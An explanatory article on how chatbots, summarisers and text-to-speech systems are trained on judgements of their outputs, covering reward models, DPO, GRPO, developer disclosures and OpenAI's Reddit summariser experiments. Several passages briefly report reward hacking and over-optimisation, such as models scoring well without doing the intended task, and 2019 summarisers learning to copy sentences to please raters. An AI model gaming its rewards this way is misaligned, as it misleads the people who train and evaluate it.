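# Human feedback training in chatbots, summarisers and text-to-speech systems

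## How models are trained on judgements of their outputs

Feedback-based fine-tuning adjusts an already trained language model by training it on judgements of its outputs. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by repeating that prediction. In the best-known form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Most widely used chatbots and a growing number of text-to-speech systems have had this kind of training. Developers often use the name RLHF even when the judgements do not come from people.

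Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind first used human comparisons to train agents for video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied the method to a summariser in 2020 and to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

### Pretraining and imitation

A developer first pretrains a network on a very large body of text, adjusting the network to predict each next token better. The resulting base model continues text whether or not the continuation is a useful answer. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave two sentences about Bush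 and his terms in office.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for part of that difference. The developer collects prompts with good answers, some written by people and some by other models, and trains the network to reproduce the answers token by token. A base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, but after SFT it answers the question.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's summariser, that training a model to imitate written answers makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. Imitation also pulls the model towards both the weak and the good examples in the data, and it requires someone to write the answers. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data*,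 and that is the main practical reason for training on comparisons.

### The reward model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better by a rater. The rater only compares the two outputs, so both may contain mistakes.

A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any output. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, replacing the part that predicts tokens with one that produces a single number, $r$. They then assume a simple link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

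$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 points to every score would not change these predictions, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

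Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. For a prompt $x$ with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one output 1 point higher than another. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. In the second case, training brings the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

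### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The language model now writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of outputs that score well. A reward model is only reliable for text similar to its training data, and without some constraint the language model will drift towards outputs with inflated scores. Past some point the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

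The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting from the starting model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the output under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and an output that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20$, or 0.3, which leaves 1.7. Another output scores 2.5 but has become 22,000 times as probable. Its penalty is 1.0, which leaves 1.5, so the output with the lower raw score wins. A factor of 22,000 is less extreme than it looks: a 100-token output gets there if each token becomes about 10.5% more probable. The penalty also discourages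 the model from settling on one high-scoring style of answer for everything.

Stiennon and colleagues maximised this reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), for years the standard algorithm. PPO needs another network, the value model, to predict the reward. An output that scores higher than predicted has a positive "advantage", and PPO raises the probability of its tokens. If the output scores lower, the advantage is negative and PPO lowers their probability. To keep each update small, PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the version of the model that wrote the output. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction brings no further gain in the objective PPO maximises. In the 2020 summariser, the reward model and value model were each as large as the language model itself. The reward model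 gave each summary a single score, which didn't show which words were responsible for it.

### DPO, GRPO and GSPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

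Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains, with the model in training $\pi$ in place of the ideal one, is an implied reward:

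$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose that after some training the preferred output is twice as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied rewards are +0.07 and −0.07. The gap of 0.14 corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring the right output, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach the 73% of the earlier example, the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of 22,000. For two 100-token outputs, this happens if each token of the preferred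 one becomes 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one 5% less. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO trains on a fixed file of pairs and needs no new outputs during training, so it takes little compute. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has continued to prevail over simpler methods, even though it takes more engineering.

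Two newer algorithms make reinforcement learning more stable or reduce the computation it needs. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, drops PPO's value model. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each score, usually dividing the result by the standard deviation. If four outputs score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) keeps this comparison but limits each update differently. GRPO applies the limit to each token's probability ratio, while GSPO applies it to one ratio for the whole output, adjusted for length, which suits a reward that also applies to the whole output. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed GSPO, reported that long GRPO runs could collapse beyond recovery and that GSPO trained more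 stably, especially on models that use only some of their parts to process each token. Its published comparison used mathematics and programming problems, so it is weak evidence about speech.

Developers now combine several of these steps to train a chatbot. The recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. By 2026 some developers were training separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distilling them into one. These longer recipes still include preference training, which Lambert associates mostly with style and qualities that are hard to define.

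### Who or what does the judging

In the formulas above, a preference pair has the same form whoever marked it, and a reward is just a number, so a product's training method does not show whose judgement shaped it. These judgements come from four main sources.

| Source | Usual form of the judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | A choice between two outputs, often on a graded scale | Contractors comparing summaries of the same post |
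| Users | Side-by-side choices, thumbs up or down, blind votes | Votes on Arena, a site that hides the names of the competing models |
| Other models (AI feedback) | A language model picks or scores outputs, following written criteria | A model marking the more helpful of two replies |
| Automatic measures | A computed score or a check against a known answer | The share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong |

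Paid raters are expensive, and they disagree. Stiennon and colleagues answered their raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Even with careful work, then, people disagree on about one comparison in four because of taste or error. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data vendor at around half a million dollars, for weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early material.

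Users cost less and are closer to the people a product serves, but a company may use their clicks only to compare models and never to train them, and outsiders can't tell the difference. AI feedback is cheaper still, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he also knew of no open model whose makers had released both all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

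The boundaries between these categories are sometimes unclear. A reward model trained on people's choices is not AI feedback, because it approximates the judgements of those people. Automatic measures of speech often use neural networks too, but each network measures one property, such as whether a recording matches its script, rather than overall quality.

### Why the same methods work for speech

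Many modern text-to-speech systems are language models. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) describe the usual design in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*. A tokeniser converts recorded speech into a sequence of speech tokens, which are units from a fixed inventory. A language model reads the text and predicts the speech tokens one after another, just as a chatbot predicts words. Further networks then turn the tokens into a waveform. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes one version with 25 tokens per second and another with 12.5 steps per second. Each step in the second version has 16 codes, one mainly for the content of the speech and 15 for acoustic detail.

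The earlier formulas also apply to speech once it is represented as a sequence of tokens with probabilities. Gao and colleagues write out the same reward-model loss, KL penalty and DPO loss, with speech tokens in place of words. The argument against pure imitation applies too. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) points out that SFT produces coherent speech but optimises the likelihood of the training data, which may not match what listeners prefer, and uses GRPO to address this.

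Gao and colleagues also list ways in which speech is harder. The system has to convert its tokens to audio before anyone can listen, which takes extra computation. Its readings of the same sentence tend to sound alike, so it is difficult to say which is better. A recording can also be clear but dull, or expressive but mispronounced, and a single verdict of good or bad doesn't record which. In their own DPO experiment, they produced five recordings of each text and picked the preferred and rejected ones by error rate and speaker similarity, without any listeners, though the paper presents DPO as a form of RLHF.

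Their alternative predicts rewards from the speech tokens, without generating audio. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026) reports that CosyVoice 3, a later text-to-speech model, uses the same technique. Feedback on the token predictor can change only what the tokens control. When Gao and colleagues trained a system to aim for poor sound quality, 2 on a scale of 5, the tokens scored 2.20 but the finished audio scored 3.77, because the networks that turn tokens into audio had been trained on clean recordings and cleaned up the sound.

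The effect of human feedback on a chatbot that speaks depends on which model is trained on it. In the simplest arrangement, a text chatbot writes a reply and a separate voice system reads it aloud, so feedback on the chatbot affects only the wording. A developer can also tune the voice system on feedback, which changes pronunciation, pace and tone but not the words. Alternatively, a single model can take in speech and produce speech. A listener who prefers one of its replies may be responding to the content or the delivery, and developers cannot tell which from a preference pair alone.

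### How researchers measure the results

Intelligibility is the easiest quality to measure. A speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic recording, and the word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the script. One wrong word in a twenty-word sentence gives 5%. The character error rate (CER) counts characters instead, which suits languages such as Chinese, where writing does not mark word boundaries. Gao and colleagues used a reward based on speech recognition to cut the error rate of CosyVoice 2 from 1.56% to 0.78% on a Chinese test and from 6.91% to 5.58% on a set of hard sentences. Error rates include some mistakes made by the recogniser. They also do not measure prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and phrasing of speech), so monotone speech can have an error rate of zero.

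Speaker similarity matters when a system copies a particular voice. A speaker-verification network, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the score reflects how closely the two lists match. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. Developers use both measures as rewards as well as tests, so an improvement is less informative than it would be if they were used only as tests.

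Improving one quality can also damage another. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes training Qwen3-TTS with DPO and then GSPO, using rewards for expressiveness, sound quality, intelligibility and speaker similarity together. On one test set, speaker similarity still fell from 0.72 to 0.62, and the word error rate rose from 1.23% to 1.51%.

Researchers measure overall speech quality by asking listeners to rate recordings, normally from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score (MOS), and Gao and colleagues call it the gold standard. Because listening tests are slow, many papers report a score from a network such as UTMOS or DNSMOS, which predicts how people would rate a recording. These predicted scores are sometimes also labelled MOS, although they are automatic measures.

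In paired voting, people see or hear two anonymous outputs and choose one. An Elo score, borrowed from chess, summarises each system's wins and losses against the others. On the usual scale, a system 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, so a reward gap of 1, which predicts a 73% preference, equals about 174 Elo points. Like rewards, Elo scores are relative, and they depend on who votes, what prompts they try and which other systems are in the pool.

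## Which products are known to be trained on feedback

Developers have published less about the feedback used to train recent chatbots than they did for the models of 2022 and 2023. Google and xAI have said that they used human preferences in training recent models. Anthropic reports that it pays people to choose between outputs, while the training section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions neither raters nor human feedback. The fullest descriptions come from Apple and from companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

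The inventory below uses four grades of evidence. "Detailed" means the developer has explained how it collected human judgements and trained on them. "Stated" means the developer reports using them but gives no method. "Inferred" means the evidence concerns an earlier model or a supplier's model. "Undisclosed" means the developer has not said whether it used them. The grades measure how much developers have disclosed, so a product with a low grade may have had a great deal of feedback training.

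### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but that does not establish how it trained a model released in 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra therefore did not simply inherit the preferences that raters had trained into GPT-4.

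The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about reasoning. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to work through a long chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not say there whether people, models or programs do the grading.

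According to the training summary, OpenAI may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, unless they opt out. The company and its vendors also create data, some of it with experienced professionals. Any of this data could include preference pairs, but conversations can also serve as text to imitate, and professionals may have written model answers or marking schemes. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, still listed information from "human trainers" among the training data. The corresponding section for GPT-6 Astra lacks that phrase, but this is weak evidence that the training changed, because the training summary published a day earlier still refers to vendors and professionals.

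Earlier raters may also have had an indirect influence. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data, and text from a model tuned on human preferences can pass on some of that model's habits. This evidence is one release old, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

Anthropic is more direct about paid raters. It reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It doesn't give the number of comparisons or name an algorithm. The statement is about Anthropic's models in general, and it doesn't specify whether the workers' choices train a reward model or only help staff compare candidate versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has almost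 the same wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training summary of the November card either. This repeated wording is good evidence that Anthropic still pays for comparisons, but it is weak evidence about how any particular model was trained.

Claude's training also uses feedback that doesn't come from human raters. Anthropic writes that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave. The September card has a section on reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) in reinforcement learning environments. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. That is a fair description of the training recipe, but the use of paid preference workers is on record.

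The clearest short statement is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which lists "human-preference data" among the post-training data, along with instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data. This wording shows that people's preferences were used in training, but not whether those people were contractors or users, or how much their choices counted. Google uses nearly the same sentence for Gemma 4, its open-weight model.

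Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card and describes the newer model as based on the older one. Because Google has confirmed this connection, inferring how Gemini 3.1 Pro was trained from Gemini 3 Pro is much safer than inferring how GPT-6 Astra was trained from GPT-4. The inference still doesn't cover any feedback Google added between the two Gemini models.

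The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, marks Google "Not disclosed" on how it acquires data, although Google listed some methods. The assessors wanted a complete list of which of seven methods Google uses, including having people create or annotate data. Google introduced its list with "for example", so they could not tell whether anything was missing.

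### Other assistants and open-weight models

xAI's model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, names human feedback, verifiable rewards and model grading as its reinforcement learning techniques, but does not say how much of each it used. When the company announced Grok 4.1 that November, it wrote that it had used reasoning models as reward models to improve style, personality and helpfulness. These are qualities for which developers had traditionally relied on people's choices.

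Meta announced in April 2025 that its assistant, Meta AI, ran on Llama 4. It said it had trained the model with light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light direct preference optimisation. Meta did not say who had judged the preference pairs, and the announcement does not cover later models behind the assistant. Meta had published far more about Llama 4's predecessor, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training with human comparisons. Raters could edit the better answer, which produced a three-way ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers.

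Apple's technical reports of 2024 and 2025 describe SFT followed by RLHF for the models that run on its devices. In the 2024 work, raters chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. They also graded each answer for following instructions, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Gemini, so the earlier reports may not apply to those models.

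*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward used in the model's general reinforcement learning stage. Rules check features such as format, a model compares some answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data scores the rest. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the developers used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, they used a model that judged each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

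The French company Mistral has described its training less consistently. In 2024 it reported that it had trained Mixtral 8x7B Instruct with DPO on a "paired feedback dataset", but did not say who or what judged the responses. Its 2025 paper on Magistral, a reasoning model, gives much more detail. Automatic checks rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, the right format and replies in the user's language. Neither paper shows how Mistral trains the assistant it sells today.

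The dates in the table matter as much as the grades, because a detailed report from 2025 can be less useful than a vague one from 2026 for learning about a current product.

| Product or family | Evidence and date | Feedback reported | Judges | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning with grading | Not identified | Stated for grading; inferred for raters |
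| Claude | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card, September 2026 | Preference selection; reinforcement learning | Paid raters; other graders not specified | Stated |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | Human-preference data; reinforcement learning | People, of unspecified kind; others not specified | Stated; inferred for 3.1 Pro |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 announcement, April 2025 | Reinforcement learning and DPO | Not identified | Inferred |
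| Grok | Grok 4 card, August 2025; Grok 4.1 announcement, November 2025 | Several reinforcement learning methods | People, models and automatic checks | Stated |
| Copilot | Its suppliers' documents | Depends on the model in use | Depends on the supplier | Inferred |
| Apple on-device models | Technical reports, 2024 and 2025 | SFT, then RLHF | Raters | Detailed; inferred for successors |
| Qwen | Qwen3 report, May 2025 | Three kinds of reward | People (through a reward model), models and automatic checks | Detailed |
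| DeepSeek | V3.2 report, December 2025 | Rule-based rewards and written criteria | Automatic checks and models | Detailed |
| Mistral | Mixtral paper, January 2024; Magistral paper, June 2025 | DPO for Mixtral; GRPO for Magistral | Not identified for Mixtral; automatic checks for Magistral | Stated for Mixtral; detailed for Magistral |
| Llama | Llama 3 paper, July 2024; Llama 4 announcement, April 2025 | Human comparisons and DPO for Llama 3 | Raters for Llama 3; not identified for Llama 4 | Detailed for Llama 3; stated for Llama 4 |
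| Text-to-speech systems | Research papers and technical reports, 2025 and 2026 | DPO, GRPO and GSPO | Often automatic measures, sometimes listeners | Detailed for some open systems; undisclosed for many products |

### Llama 2-Chat, an example of full disclosure

Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues described in detail in *Llama 2* how Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023. They began with 27,540 written examples for supervised fine-tuning, having found that a few thousand good examples worked better than millions from outside datasets. They then collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 batches. Open datasets brought the total for reward modelling to about 2.9 million comparisons.

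A rater wrote a prompt, received two answers and chose one. The answers usually came from different versions of the model, to make them more varied. The rater also marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta used these grades to add a margin, $m$, to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

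If the preferred answer scores 1 point more than the other, the loss without a margin is 0.31. In one setting Meta tested, a "significantly better" choice had a margin of 1, which raises the loss to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. A choice marked "negligibly better" has no margin, so its loss stays at 0.31.

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model for each. An answer can be helpful but unsafe, and a single score would have left the trade-off between the two implicit. The helpfulness model's preferences matched those of raters on only 63% of the comparisons in Meta's own helpfulness test. The figure was 81% when raters had found one answer significantly better and 55% when they saw almost no difference.

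Meta produced five RLHF versions of the chatbot. For the first four, it used rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on that answer. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these answers, and Meta also trained the smaller models on them. For the last version, Meta added PPO. During PPO, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever a prompt had a safety tag or the safety score fell below 0.15.

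Meta kept the reward model reliable by collecting new batches of comparisons as the chatbot's answers changed. The total of 1.4 million comparisons understates the work involved, because Meta could not have got the same result by buying them all at the start.

Meta released the model's weights and described the training process, but it did not release its own preference data. Other researchers could therefore follow the method but could not examine the preferences that shaped the chatbot.

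### More automatic checks and more AI feedback

By 2025 many developers were doing much of their reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or run code against tests, so this training doesn't need people to choose between outputs or a reward model to predict their choices.

The same GRPO calculation works with these rewards. If one of four attempts at a problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.7 for the correct attempt and −0.6 for each of the others. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

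Training on checkable tasks can achieve a lot with little data. The Qwen team used 3,995 problems in the reasoning stage for Qwen3. Over 170 training steps, its largest model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The number of problems isn't comparable with Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, because the model attempts each problem many times and checking an answer takes almost no effort. Still, the result shows why developers with a fixed budget would move towards such tasks.

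*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually precise account of how preference-based rewards were used. In the final reinforcement learning stage, they were used only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The developers reported that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. Rewards for correct answers are less prone to this over-optimisation, although automatic checks can also be exploited, for example when a faulty program passes the tests.

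The preferences in that last stage came mostly from AI feedback. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 preference pairs by asking DeepSeek-V3 which of two answers was better. It asked four times for each pair, varying the order of the answers to reduce bias towards the first or second, and kept only pairs with a clear difference.

Those 400 steps make up less than a quarter of the stage, but a small share of the training can have a large influence on how a chatbot sounds. The finished model scored 25% higher than the previous checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17% higher on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a model judges general answers. Its results in mathematics and programming improved only slightly. The stage changed more than the reward, so the gains cannot all be attributed to preferences.

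The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have not published comparable figures for the proportion of training examples, steps or computing power that depends on human choices. "Human-preference data" in a model card could refer to millions of new comparisons or to a small set for tone and safety.

People also influence feedback without comparing outputs. They write the criteria that a model applies, choose the problems whose answers a program checks and decide which behaviours count as violations. The professionals who created data for GPT-6 Astra may have done some of this work. A developer could stop buying preference pairs and still depend heavily on the judgement of the people who write the tests and criteria.

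### Products built on another company's model

Many companies build assistants on another company's model without training it further. A retailer that wants a customer service bot can rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, write instructions for it and connect it to the retailer's returns policy. When a customer asks a question, the software sends the model the question, the instructions and the relevant part of the policy. None of this changes the model's parameters, so all of the bot's feedback training comes from the model's developer.

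The raters whose choices shaped the model were not judging replies to that retailer's customers. If they favoured long, reassuring answers, the bot will tend to answer questions about returns that way. The retailer can ask for two sentences and will usually get them, but only while that instruction is in the prompt. A thumbs-down in the shop's chat window goes to the retailer, and affects the underlying model only if the supplier receives it and trains on it. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API by default.

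Microsoft's Copilot is a large-scale example. It runs mainly on OpenAI's models, but since September 2025 Microsoft has also offered Claude in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so two people using Copilot may get answers that different groups of raters helped shape. Software tools also inherit any feedback training in the models they use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a customer that was integrating the model into Devin, a coding agent, on the day of release.

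A company can also fine-tune the model on its own examples. This training starts from the supplier's tuned parameters, so the earlier preferences remain except where the new training overrides them. A company that starts from an open-weight base model inherits no such chat preferences unless the pretraining data contained a lot of text from other chatbots.

A model can also acquire preferences just from training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning answers generated during the development of R1, and gave them no reinforcement learning. Judged only by their last training step, these models would count as having no feedback training, even though they learned to imitate answers that feedback had already influenced.

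## Summarising Reddit posts: better liked, but more accurate?

Companies disclose little about the feedback used to train current chatbots, so much of the clearest evidence on its effects comes from published experiments. OpenAI's 2020 summariser experiment is one of the best documented. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, described how they managed their raters, and had people score the summaries for accuracy as well as overall quality. People preferred the summaries from models trained on feedback and also rated them as more accurate. A later study of other summarisers found that similar training lowered an automatic score for factual consistency.

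### The 2019 attempt

OpenAI had tried the method on summaries a year earlier, but the attempt failed in an instructive way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 60,000 human judgements. For each text, a rater from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries.

The resulting models were "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening text. Raters preferred these summaries to those of supervised models and even to summaries written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article, which anyone can extract without a language model.

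The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model learned to give copied text higher scores, and the summariser then learned to copy.

The raters also judged quality differently from the researchers. On Reddit posts, they picked the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

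### Choosing the posts and training the raters

For the 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts, each summarised by the person who wrote it. They removed duplicates, kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts whose summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, to limit the influence of length. That left 123,169 posts, and they held out about 5% of these for validation. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships.

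Reddit posts were also a better test than news articles. Journalists put the main points first, so copying the opening of an article makes a decent summary, but this usually doesn't work for a Reddit post.

The team recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush. New raters did paid practice comparisons, and immediately after some of them they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. It also held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements.

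Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story can easily miss. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

The instructions listed six qualities in descending order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, conciseness and matching the style. A rater could therefore follow the instructions and still choose a summary with a small error over a correct one that missed the post's main point.

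The team collected 64,832 comparisons. The 77% agreement between raters and researchers mentioned earlier comes from a subset in which one model had written both summaries. Over the whole training set, agreement was an estimated 73%, and raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where several raters had judged the same pair, taking the majority view of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one judgement for most pairs, preferring more comparisons to cleaner ones. These figures are much higher than the 46% of 2019, partly because raters had two choices instead of four.

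### A small model beats a larger one

The researchers measured how often raters preferred each model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users. Raters preferred the summaries from the feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The two models were not compared directly, but both were compared with the Reddit users' summaries. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still.

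Feedback had also made the summaries longer, and a longer summary has room for more information. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. They estimated that at equal lengths, the larger feedback model's win rate would fall by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size.

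Copying explains less. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, it was 46.0% after feedback training and 48.9% after supervised training. The smaller feedback model copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, 53.3% against 49.0%, but neither was a "smart copier" like the 2019 models.

The raters worked for thousands of hours, and the team could not afford to spend as much again on having people write excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that feedback beat imitation of the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of raters' time than writing them.

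### Coverage, accuracy and the beach date

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary that made any claim not in the post, however minor, could score no more than 5 for accuracy. The feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the Reddit users.

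Stiennon and colleagues printed one short post with three summaries. In the post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring and what to do on his "first ever date", although he had a girlfriend for three years. He is going to the beach the next day with a woman he met at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle for half an hour to get there, and the weather isn't good enough for swimming.

The supervised model wrote that the poster was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days before, and wanted to know what to bring and do. This is correct but omits that it is his first date, which is why he is so anxious for advice. The feedback model included the first date, the cycling and the request for tips, added that he was "a bit nervous and excited", and ended by thanking the reader.

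The feedback summary is easy to prefer. It is also the longest, at 28 words, compared with 25 for the supervised model's summary and 21 for the man's own. Its only error is a small one of degree, as he is "really nervous" in the post. His own summary is less accurate. It describes a first date after three years in a relationship, which suggests a recent break-up that the post never mentions, and it describes him as "terrified" when he is "a bit scared" in the post.

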